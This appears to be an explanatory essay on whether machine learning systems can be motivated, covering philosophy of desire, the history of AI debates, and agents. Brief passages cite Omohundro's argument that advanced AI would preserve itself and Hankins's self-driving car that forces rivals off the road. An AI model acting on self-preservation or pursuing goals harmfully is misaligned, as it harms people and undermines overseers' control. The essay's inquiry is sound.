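# Can machines be motivated, and does it matter for progress and safety?

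## The argument and its history

Motivation, in the broadest sense, is whatever starts, directs and sustains a system's behaviour towards an outcome. Hunger sends an animal looking for food, and ambition may keep a chemist in the laboratory until midnight. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the early decades of the digital computer about whether a machine could have motivation. The question now mostly concerns machine learning systems, which get their abilities from data instead of from rules a programmer writes.

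Many people hold that such systems want nothing. A chatbot sits idle until someone types a question, and on this view it does not mind how the conversation ends. From there people reach two quite different conclusions, by way of three claims:

1. Machine learning systems have no personal motivation.
2. What has no motivation cannot drive progress by itself.
3. What has no motivation will not turn against people.

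Together, (1) and (2) imply that machine learning systems cannot drive progress by themselves, so people will always have to provide the motivation. If (1) and (3) are true, these systems will not turn against us, though they may still malfunction or be used by people who mean harm.

The two inferences share a premise, but a person can accept either without the other. Someone could believe that a machine without drive would never carry a research programme through, and still fear it because a machine that people have misdirected can do a great deal of damage. Someone else could believe that an indifferent machine would prove theorem after theorem on request, and would be harmless because it did not care which theorems it proved. A good objection to the claim about progress therefore does not weaken the claim about safety, or vice versa. Those who accept both inferences face a dilemma, because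 an engineer who gives a machine motivation so that it will make progress removes the reason for thinking it safe.

Machines' lack of motivation has been seen both as a defect and as a comfort. In MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden argues that engineers should repair it, since without motivation a series of machines, each designing a cleverer one, "might quickly sputter out". Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun find it reassuring in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, arguing that AI never went through natural selection and so never acquired a survival instinct. An essayist put the reassuring view more bluntly in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026): "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire."

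The argument depends on what "motivation" means in each of the numbered claims. To say that a machine has none might mean that it feels nothing, that it has nothing at stake for itself, that it pursues only goals that somebody gave it, or that its behaviour does not aim at any outcome at all. Some of these claims are much easier to defend than others. If (1) is true in one sense of the word but (2) or (3) is plausible only in another, the conclusion does not follow.

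### The early dispute

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines that learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and may do so too fast for the programmers to follow. People might not understand how a machine did its task until long after it had finished, so although they could criticise it in principle, their criticism would come too late to matter. Wiener bases this worry on the machine's speed and ability to learn, and does not assume that the machine wants anything.

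Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program was among the first to improve with practice, replied in the same journal that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

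Samuel denied that a machine can have a goal of its own, meaning one that no designer, user or prompt specified. He did not deny that a machine can pursue goals. His subsidiary intentions are what later writers call instrumental goals, which a system pursues only as a means to something else. He and Wiener may have disagreed less than the tone suggests. A programmer can specify every rule by which a machine learns and still be astonished by what it learns, just as someone who knows all the rules of chess can be astonished by a game.

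Two years later the statistician I. J. Good (1962) addressed the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied briefly that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile is a useful case because it is motivated in one sense of the word but not in others. Presumably it feels nothing, it is built to destroy itself and has no stake in surviving, and somebody else chose its target. Yet it is goal-directed, since it changes course to follow a moving target. It also does harm without wanting to, but nobody would say it had turned against people, because it does what those who fired it intended.

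The psychologist Ulric Neisser shifted the argument from will and feeling alone to how thinking is organised. His 1963 *Science* article "The Imitation of Man by Machine" listed three features of human thought that he found missing from every program then running or planned. Human thinking is part of a long process of growth and development, it begins in close association with emotions and never quite loses that connection, and almost all human activity serves many motives at once. A woman playing chess with her nephew may want to win, to let him enjoy himself, and to be done by supper. A single move may reflect all three motives, whereas a chess program of 1963 had only the goal of winning.

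Neisser's complaint about motives is narrower than claim (1). He said, in effect, that a program has only one motive, rather than none, and that this makes it unlike us.

Herbert Simon accepted much of this. With Allen Newell, he had built some of the first problem-solving programs and used them as theories of how people think. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, conceded that emotion was largely missing from such theories and that a single top-level goal seemed to drive most existing programs. He set out to answer Neisser on emotion and multiple motives, and left growth and development for another paper. He insisted that his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers. But he answered by showing what a certain kind of information processor could do, so his answer also bears on machines.

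Simon began with a serial processor, one that does only a few things at a time, which is how he thought the human nervous system basically works. The natural way to run such a processor is a hierarchy of routines. For example, the routine for walking to the 1400 block is to walk the length of a block, cross the intersection, and check whether you have arrived, repeating until you have. Within it, the routine for walking the length of a block is to step with the left foot, then the right, and check for the end of the block. Every step serves the routine above it, so everything the system does serves the goal at the top, which is why the system is single-minded.

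The system also needs rules for when to end a routine, and Simon described four. It can stop when it has reached its goal, or when it has come close enough, which he called satisficing. It can also stop when its time runs out and take the best option found so far (impatience), or when it has tried all its methods and failed (discouragement). Although impatience and discouragement are named after human moods, a program can test for all four conditions.

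With those pieces in place, a serial system can serve several goals. It can queue them, finishing its current task before attending to a new need. This works as long as the needs together take up only a small part of the available time and the system detects each one early enough to meet it. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough to leave time to find food before starvation. If needs recur regularly, as the need for sleep does, the system can instead give each a fixed turn.

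A single goal can also include several conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman at dinner, who satisfies his hunger with roast beef that he has paid for, that someone has cooked, and that he eats with a knife and fork in a dinner jacket. We need not single out one of these conditions as the goal. We could as well say that he wants to dine in his jacket. The chess programs of the day already weighed the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's mobility when choosing a move. Simon argued that if programs still looked single-minded, this was largely because their programmers had given them simple criteria, not because the machinery for richer ones was missing.

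Up to this point Simon had not needed emotion in his account. He used "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given moment. He introduced emotion because queues are too slow for emergencies. Someone who finishes a paragraph before attending to a falling branch may be hit by it. So the system needs an interrupt, a process that runs alongside the main work and can suspend the current routine, which may resume later. Sudden noises, bodily needs and frightening memories can all trigger it. Simon imagined hunger and thirst as levels that rise with the hours of deprivation and trigger the interrupt when they cross a threshold. He proposed that much of what we call emotional behaviour is this interrupt at work. A beginner on a bicycle, for example, keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. A practised cyclist has made keeping balance part of the task, so they rarely need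 to break off and, on Simon's account, are less emotional about it too.

Simon offered a theory with some working parts, but no running system with a full set of needs. EPAM, a program that modelled rote learning, could already break off to notice that a new syllable had appeared. Simon made it hard to maintain that a program by its nature can serve only one motive. But he said explicitly that he would not be much concerned with feelings, and he did not ask where a machine's goals would come from. An animal's body supplies its hunger, whereas someone has to write hunger into a program. A reader who accepts (1) because machines feel nothing, or because their goals come from someone else, could agree with everything in Simon's paper.

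Others built on it. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) argued that people have several independent sources of motivation and no single top-level goal from which the rest derive. They also described a setting for designing an agent with some of these features. (An agent is a system that takes actions over several steps and adjusts them to their results.) The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, interviewed for Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, singled out a program called MINDER, which simulates a nursemaid in charge of several unpredictable babies. The nursemaid has to feed them and keep them out of ditches, but she has only two hands and can't be in two places at once. The program sorts her tasks by urgency, importance and whether they can wait, then schedules her actions accordingly. Boden thinks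 this captures some of what anxiety does, but that it leaves open whether a machine could feel anxious.

### How present systems learn and act

Programmers wrote the goals into most of the programs that Neisser and Simon discussed, so a sceptic could point to the line of code. The rest of the argument depends on how present systems differ from those programs.

The core of such a system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a measure of how far its output is from what they want. An algorithm then changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss, without anyone deciding what each number should be.

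A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training the network to reduce this loss over enormous quantities of text teaches it a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because these help with prediction.

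In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries things, and a number called the reward scores the results. In a game, the reward might be one for a win and zero for a loss. The algorithm then adjusts the network so that behaviour that led to more reward becomes more likely. Despite its name, the reward in the procedure itself is only the number the algorithm uses to strengthen some behaviour over other behaviour. Whether a system trained this way comes to want reward, or to want anything, is a separate question.

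A model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant. If asked a question, it may continue with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. So developers train it further, on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, where rewards may come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting the model use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before answering.

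After training, people steer the model with prompts. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, which includes the user's request and often standing instructions from the company that runs the service. A prompt does not normally change the network's numbers, but it can greatly change what the network does. A language model can therefore get a goal either from its training or from a user who types it in.

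Developers turn a language model into an agent by placing it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is done or when it reaches a limit on time or money, both of which Simon would have recognised as stopping rules.

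These loops have made the old argument pressing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents now work for hours at a stretch on software and research, including AI research. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will speed up dramatically before 2030 if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research, though they also think a slowdown plausible. How laboratories will run now depends on whether such systems need people to keep pushing them. It also matters whether agents might work against the people they serve when nobody is watching.

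These agents are not much like a chatbot that waits for a question, but that is not enough to conclude that (1) has failed, because somebody still set the task. But nobody specified most of the smaller aims that an agent takes up along the way, such as repairing a broken test or looking for a missing file. Samuel could count these aims as indirectly the programmer's own when a programmer had written the rules for deriving them, but no programmer wrote those rules in a trained network.

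## What it means to be motivated

Someone who takes an umbrella usually wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. If she expected sunshine, or liked getting wet, she would leave it behind. Jebari and Lundborg write in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that explaining an action by a belief and a desire together is still the most widely accepted way of understanding action. They repeat a popular comparison in which beliefs are a map and desires are the destinations. In this comparison, better beliefs make a desire easier to satisfy but can't create one.

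Many people who accept claim (1), that machine learning systems have no personal motivation, seem to picture a machine with accurate beliefs about the world but no desires. Training a language model to predict enormous quantities of text does look more like improving its beliefs than giving it desires. To test this picture, we need a way to distinguish beliefs from desires in a system that may feel nothing.

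Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Suppose a till receipt and a shopping list both include milk, and there is no milk in the bag. The receipt is wrong, but the list isn't, and the shopper should go back and get milk rather than cross it off. A belief is like the receipt, since it should match the world, while a desire is like the list, since the world satisfies it by coming to match it.

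The literal meaning of this comparison is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). It might mean that the world tends to cause our true beliefs, whereas our desires tend to cause the world to satisfy them. Or it might mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. A thermostat fits the causal reading, since the room changes the thermometer's reading and the setting on the dial changes the room. It is harder to say that the room *ought* to match the dial. The householder would like it to, but if everyone has moved out, it's not clear that anything goes wrong when the room gets cold.

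### Theories of desire

Direction of fit distinguishes desires from beliefs, but it does not settle what a desire is. The most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. In the simplest version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. This is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Many philosophers therefore add beliefs to the definition, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. From here on, "desire" has this meaning unless stated otherwise.

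Even the improved version has counterexamples. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by holding that a desire has the function of bringing about its own satisfaction. On their view, the player's anxious belief is not a desire to double fault, because producing double faults is not its function.

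A machine could have desires under any of these versions. It would need belief-like states and would have to choose its actions based on them, but it would not have to feel anything. If desires are states with a certain function, being designed might even help a machine have them. Millikan and Papineau had biological functions in mind, but designers also give parts functions.

Claim (1) looks much more plausible if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure. On this theory, to want tea is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to you that you have tea, and displeasure when it seems that you don't. Galen Strawson supported the theory by imagining creatures that can feel but are incapable of acting. They would still seem to want the things that would please them. Critics reply that getting what we want usually *causes* pleasure, so the desire and the pleasure must be different things.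 On this theory, a machine that feels nothing has no desires, however hard it works for an outcome. But anyone who infers from this that machines can't drive progress, or can't turn against people, has to explain why doing those things requires feeling pleasure.

Other philosophers hold that to desire something is to believe it good, or for it to appear good. Rats are a problem for this view, because a rat seems to want to get away from a cat but doesn't seem to think of anything as good. If rats can have desires anyway, a machine could have them without any idea of goodness. Language models raise a different difficulty. They write fluently about why honesty is good, but it is far from obvious what they believe about honesty, if they believe anything.

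Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, argues from neuroscience that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, a kind of unconscious learning. This theory has the odd consequence that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about.

The learning theory seems to fit machines that train by reinforcement learning. When a chess program trains this way, winning makes it more likely to repeat the moves that led to the win. But the software that counts the wins is often separate from the network that chooses the moves, so whether "the system" uses a representation of winning depends on where we draw its boundary. And once engineers finish training and freeze the network's numbers, a desire has no more learning to drive. Taken strictly, the theory seems to imply that the program stops wanting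 to win when training ends, even though it then plays at its best.

Some philosophers hold holistic theories, on which a creature desires something if it has enough of several typical features, such as acting to get it, enjoying it, judging it good, and attending to reasons for it. How many features are enough is often vague, so a machine with some of them might be a borderline case. There would then be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether it wants anything.

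### Four distinctions

People who agree about what a desire is can still talk past each other about motivation, because the word covers several contrasts at once.

A system pursues final goals for their own sake, and instrumental goals only as a means to other goals. Philosophers often call the corresponding desires intrinsic and instrumental. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his daughter to be well for her own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if she weren't. Instrumental goals arise when a rational system already pursues one thing and comes to believe that another would help, since it will then pursue that as well. Final goals can't arise this way, so Samuel had to trace a machine's subsidiary intentions back to the programmer.

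Psychologists use "intrinsic" for something else. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separable outcome. They are classifying people's reasons for doing an activity, not the goals themselves. A man who sorts tins at a food bank may find the sorting tedious and do it only so that people can eat. His motivation for sorting is extrinsic, although he wants people to eat for its own sake. (Engineers have borrowed "intrinsic motivation" for a reward that a system computes internally, which is different again.)

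Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by how much time people spend on a task once they no longer have to do it. In the "free choice" method, which Deci was using by 1971, participants first work at a task, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then tells them that they won't have to do any more of it, and leaves them alone with the task and a few other things to do. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis which found that people became less intrinsically motivated to do a task when they expected a tangible reward for it, for virtually every kind of tangible reward. We can't assume this finding applies to machines, because "reward" means something different in reinforcement learning.

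A third contrast is between a system's own goals and those that a designer, user or prompt gave it. We can't tell from a goal's origin how wholeheartedly anyone pursues it. Ryan and Deci distinguish several kinds of extrinsic motivation by how far a person has made an outside demand their own. For example, an accountant's employer may tell her to keep honest books. If she does so only because the firm would otherwise fire her, her motivation is external. If she does so to avoid feeling guilty, she has taken the demand in but still feels it as pressure (introjection). She may also come to think honest books matter (identification), and she may examine that conviction and fit it with her other values (integration). Her employer specified the goal in every case, but once she thinks honest books matter, most of us would say it is her goal too.

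The last contrast is between felt and merely functional wanting. Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that the belief-desire model characterises desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling. People often want things without feeling the desire at that moment. Someone may want new skates for months but think about them only now and then. They would probably still be pleased to get the skates, whereas a machine with merely functional wants would not be pleased about anything.

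### The intentional stance

If wanting is a matter of function, we need a way to avoid finding it everywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett addresses this problem in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its constitution and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

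Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term "intentional system" for any system whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Ascribing them, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, is often the only practical way to predict what a chess computer will do. Few opponents could follow its calculations, but they can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett thinks it is pointless to ask whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires or only behaves as if it did. By 1981 he required the predictions to be reliable and numerous, but he considered any system that meets this standard a believer in the fullest sense.

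An obvious objection is that this account lets too many things count as wanting something. Dennett raises it with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could explain why the lectern stays where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that this description gives us no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

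Dennett argues that although we are free to take the intentional stance or not, whether it works is an objective fact. He is answering the objection that whether a thing has desires seems to depend on how clever its observers are. He imagines Martians who can predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than a good engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, but he thinks they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with about the same effect on the market. Martians who saw only the movements would not see what they had in common.

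Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, though he considers it about as minimal a case of belief as there could be. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett would exclude it. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if doing so unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common. Suppose a sea creature brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single trigger and a single movement cover all the facts, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to different smells and sounds on different occasions. The only thing these episodes have in common is that each is a way of getting food, so we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food.

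Bennett's condition is the better answer to the objection that wants are attributed too easily, because it turns on the complexity of the behaviour and depends less on how much the observer knows. It also treats animals and artefacts alike, since the thermostat fails because it is too simple, not because it is a machine. Bennett accepts that this makes having wants a matter of degree. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly recommends that people discussing AI safety ask how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of debating whether it will "be an agent".

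### Six cases

Simple machines can look motivated when they aren't. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates this with an imaginary robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at any part of the image that contains enough blue. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot repeatedly shoots the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot starts shooting yellow things and doesn't resist or remove the lens.

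A mistake like this would not be enough to show that the robot has no goal, since a hungry rabbit that bites into a plastic lettuce still wants food. But Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module exactly how hologram projectors work, and the robot still shoots the hologram. So the robot is not disposed to do whatever it believes will reduce the amount of blue, and on the action-based theory it has no desire to reduce it. Alexander calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Finding this out required changing the robot's circumstances, because watching it shoot ordinary blue objects would not have shown it.

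The table compares the robot with five other systems.

| System | Varies its means to reach an outcome | Forms instrumental goals | Has a goal that nobody specified | Feels its wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No |
| Blue-minimizing robot | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes, on the board | Not a final one | Presumably not |
| Hungry rabbit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably |
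| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes, besides the employer's | Yes |
| Language model following a prompt | Yes, if it has tools | Yes | Some instrumental ones; final ones are in dispute | Unknown |

The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for motivation than the robot because it regularly brings a room back to the same temperature. But Jebari and Lundborg deny that it has any desire about the room. It switches on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a threshold, even if the room is cool and sunlight has warmed the thermometer, and it would never close the blinds.

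They say something similar about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. AlphaZero has a desire to get the pieces into a winning position, but no desire to win chess matches, or it would try to persuade people to play. Within a game, though, it easily meets Bennett's condition, because it makes many different moves in many different positions, and they all tend towards checkmate. It also pursues instrumental goals, as when it sets up one piece in order to win another. So anyone who says AlphaZero has no motivation must mean that it feels nothing, or that it didn't choose the game. A rabbit's hunger can direct it in far more situations than AlphaZero's desire can, and together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad.

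The language model is the hardest case. Suppose a prompt asks an agent to find the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin. If the railway's website is down, the agent may try a travel agency's or look for a cached timetable. These steps have nothing in common except that they help to find the train. So far the agent resembles the employee. But if we change "cheapest" to "fastest", the agent will work just as hard at that, which is a large part of why people say it doesn't mind either way. The accountant is less compliant, since she might refuse to falsify the books. Models refuse some requests too, so not everything they do comes from the prompt, although developers deliberately train them to refuse.

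Language models also write about what they want. Dennett observes that we can attribute far more desires to people because they can express them in language. Nobody could otherwise work out that a person wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He counts a person's freely given word as the very best evidence of what they want. A model's word is much weaker evidence. People write "I'd love to help" all the time, so a system trained on human writing would probably write it whether or not it had any such desire.

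### Whether a goal from a designer can be the machine's own

Some sceptics would say that none of these details matter, because people made the machine. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing for Communications of the ACM, argues that goals "are, of course, programmed in advance". In Hill's view, a machine that seems to exercise its will is really expressing a will that came earlier, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does not want to win.

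Hill looks for a place where a want could arise in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, made up of symbols, states and rules for moving between them. If the want is data on the machine's tape, we have assumed what we were trying to explain. If it is one of the states, we have to ask what gave rise to that state. Randomly flipping a bit could produce something new, but volition is supposed to be deliberate. The essayist in O'Reilly's *AI's desire* has a similar difficulty. He can easily imagine connecting AlphaGo to a speaker and having it ask passers-by for a game, but he can't imagine it wanting one, because he has seen the inside and knows that somebody made it. He wonders whether this is a fact about machines or a failure of his imagination.

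Hill's questions are just as awkward when we ask them about people. If a want is a state of someone's brain, we can ask what caused it, and the causes will include genes, parents, schooling and accidents, none of which the person chose. Evolution gave us hunger and a liking for comfort, and upbringing gave many of us a religion or a football team to support. If a goal isn't our own when it came from elsewhere, then hardly any of our goals are our own.

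Two people can have the same goal even if one caused the other to have it. A farmer may bring up his son to love farming because he wants the farm to stay in the family, and if he succeeds, the son loves farming. A machine's designer already has the goal, whereas evolution had no purposes when it gave us hunger, but this difference doesn't show that the goal is only the designer's.

Dennett thinks that what animals, including humans, believe and want depends partly on what natural selection designed them to do. Bennett replies that people attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He thinks beliefs and wants depend on how an animal does and would behave in different environments, but he gives its origins a smaller role. If an animal has always found food by running and climbing, we need some reason to expect it to dig when it needs to,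 and either evolution or the animal's own learning can provide one. Training could presumably do the same for a machine.

The blue-minimizing robot supports Bennett. Alexander traces the goal of destroying blue things to the government department that ordered the robot, and says the goal was lost as soon as someone wrote it down as code. But the goal was lost because of what the code did. If the department had ordered a robot that could learn about projectors and shoot those instead, the designers would have been the same, but there would have been much more reason to say that the robot had the goal.

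Even so, the accountant who believes in honest books seems to own her goal in a way that a chess program does not, perhaps because she endorses it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that we are persons because we can form desires about our own desires. For example, a man woken by a drunk may want to shout out of the window and also want not to act on that desire. Chess programs have no desires of this kind, but as far as anyone knows the rabbit doesn't either, and its hunger is still its own. Endorsement may be necessary for the autonomy we value in adults, but it can't be necessary for having a goal of one's own. A designer might also build endorsement into a machine, much as parents try to raise children who approve of the values they were taught.

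Another difference is that people can revise their goals. Michael Smith argues that people tend to start wanting what they believe they would want if they were rational, such as to give money to the poor. Someone who values their work may also stop valuing it under a domineering boss. A chess program can't decide that winning doesn't matter, and a language model's task usually changes because someone has typed a new prompt. But people can't get rid of hunger by thinking about it. Jebari and Lundborg hold that any agent must derive new desires from old ones or get them through an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. If so, people and machines differ in what they start with. Unlike a chess program, people start with desires that can direct them in many different situations, which Jebari and Lundborg call productive.

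It may be more useful to ask whether a system keeps pursuing a goal when nobody is telling it to. If an accountant won the lottery and kept auditing a local charity's books for free, we would learn something about her motives. Persistence alone is not enough, since a thermostat will keep switching on the heating in an empty house for years because it can do nothing else. Ryan and Deci's free-choice method deals with this by giving people something else to do, as the accountant had.

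Most language model agents stop when their task is done because engineers built the loop to end there. Engineers could instead build a loop that tells the model its task is over, leaves it its tools and notes, and lets it continue with whatever it chooses. Telling the model it may continue would itself be a prompt, and one run would be weak evidence. But if the model returned to the same project over many runs, with different wording and many other activities available, that would be better evidence that the goal was its own than any facts about who built it.

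## Whether only living things can care

Even if an agent with no task returned to the same project over many runs, some philosophers would say it didn't care about the project, because nothing would happen to the agent if the project failed. They think caring about anything requires having something at stake for yourself, as a living thing has in staying alive. If they are right, machine learning systems lack this kind of motivation, and more training won't give it to them.

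The best-known version of the argument is Boden's *Robot says*, a 2018 essay in Aeon magazine. Boden argues that nothing matters to AI systems, and compares them to John Marcher, the hero of a Henry James novella, who believes that something sets him apart from everyone else. Marcher finally learns that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the woman who has been his companion for years, which Boden thinks would make him different from other people but not from AI systems.

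She adapted the essay from a talk in Cambridge. According to the abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, we care because of our needs and accept goals only in relation to them. She concludes that computers have no real goals because they have no needs.

Boden takes her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 sorted them into five levels. The most basic are biological, such as food and sleep, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, which includes personal growth. A person can survive, unhappily, with only food and safety, but also needs love and esteem to thrive, and self-actualisation to flourish.

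The blogger Rhys Taylor quotes much of the essay in *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), including Boden's example of how goals depend on needs. A man queuing outside a baker's shop for rye bread may be hungry. He may instead hope to rise in society by making cucumber sandwiches for Lady Bracknell, or want to test the loaf because he suspects local ergot poisoning. Boden accepts that we inherit many of our goals from our culture, but she thinks that what we care about always rests on needs in the end.

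The premise that excludes machines is that only living organisms have needs. Boden says that needs are intrinsic to systems that exist autonomously, and that we can't sensibly ascribe them to artefacts. A program can work well without company or respect. If it follows any goals, we can always explain this by the goals of some human being. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it felt no satisfaction, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997.

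The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes Boden's conclusion that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, because a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". In an interview for The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, she also doubted that robots would be intelligent enough to take over. If the argument from caring is sound, it applies even to machines that are intelligent enough.

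The philosopher John Haugeland had made a similar complaint in his 1979 article "Understanding Natural Language", writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought this prevented them from understanding language. For example, if a story is about a man who loses his job and leaves the house every morning in a suit so that his wife won't find out, a reader who had never cared what anyone thought of them might miss the point. An essay on Haugeland in Epoché Magazine (2023) extends the complaint to intelligence in general, arguing that people have to understand the world correctly because their futures depend on it, whereas a computer "does not care one way or the other" and so is not intelligent.

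Haugeland's version is riskier than Boden's because it seems to predict that machines that don't care will do badly at tasks that require understanding. Language models can now explain why the man wears the suit. Haugeland could reply that they still don't really understand, but then we could infer much less from their lack of understanding about what they can do. Boden avoids this problem because she never suggests that AlphaGo would have played better if it had cared.

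### Feeling and pursuing

Boden's examples are better evidence that machines don't feel than that they don't pursue anything. AlphaGo felt nothing when it won, but its play was still goal-directed. So when Boden says that computers have no real goals, she must mean goals that involve caring.

She says almost exactly this in reply to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued that advanced AI systems would try to preserve themselves. Boden objects that he begs the question by assuming that machines can have goals "in the same (caring) sense that we do". But he may not need this assumption, since a chess program protects its king without caring what happens to it.

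Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, reaches a conclusion like Boden's from the history of the field. He divides AI's techniques into a computational tradition and a cybernetic one influenced by artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living things. He credits the cybernetic tradition with the advances in deep learning. But he thinks researchers have overwhelmingly framed AI's *problems* computationally, as making tools for people to use, and that these tools have no agency or motivations of their own. He concludes that we may blame the risks exclusively on human users, because "the robots could not care less". Boden also holds people responsible, though she includes manufacturers and retailers.

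People may be to blame for the harm a machine does, but that doesn't settle where the danger comes from. If a dog bites a postman, we blame the owner, but we need to study the dog to predict the next bite. Researchers who meant to make tools may also have produced something else, particularly if they trained it instead of writing its rules.

Peter Hankins, who wrote the blog Conscious Entities, makes a related objection to Boden in *meh bots* (2018). He agrees that no current computer has anything really the same as human motivation, but he thinks machines might do dangerous things without it. For example, a self-driving car might decide that the best way to avoid colliding with other vehicles is to force them all off the road.

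Hankins also complains that Boden never gives a convincing account of why human motives are special. They might be special because they come from feelings, such as the feeling of hunger. But if feelings help cause what we do, they are part of nature and a machine could in principle have them. If they don't, it is hard to see how they could motivate anyone. Boden herself seems to rely largely on social life. Hankins replies that a child who grew up alone on an island would surely have more motives than a computer, and that machines might have social lives too, with us or with one another.

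Human motives might instead come from the need to survive and reproduce. Hankins thinks there must be some truth in this, but that it leaves out our ability to imagine a future, decide we like it, and plan accordingly. That ability may well be part of what makes *human* motivation special, but Boden's argument depends only on explaining why anything matters to a living thing in the first place.

### Why a cell has something at stake

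The enactive approach in cognitive science tries to explain this. It goes back to the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, who with the biologist Humberto Maturana coined "autopoiesis" for a system's production of itself. A cell is the simplest example. Its chemical processes make the molecules that carry them out and the membrane that holds everything together. A factory would be a little like a cell if it made its own machines and walls from the materials delivered to it.

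In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a tension in this idea, according to Quanta Magazine. To produce itself, a cell has to take in matter and energy from its surroundings, but to remain a distinct thing it has to close itself off from them. If it sealed itself completely it would starve, and if it opened itself completely its contents would drift away.

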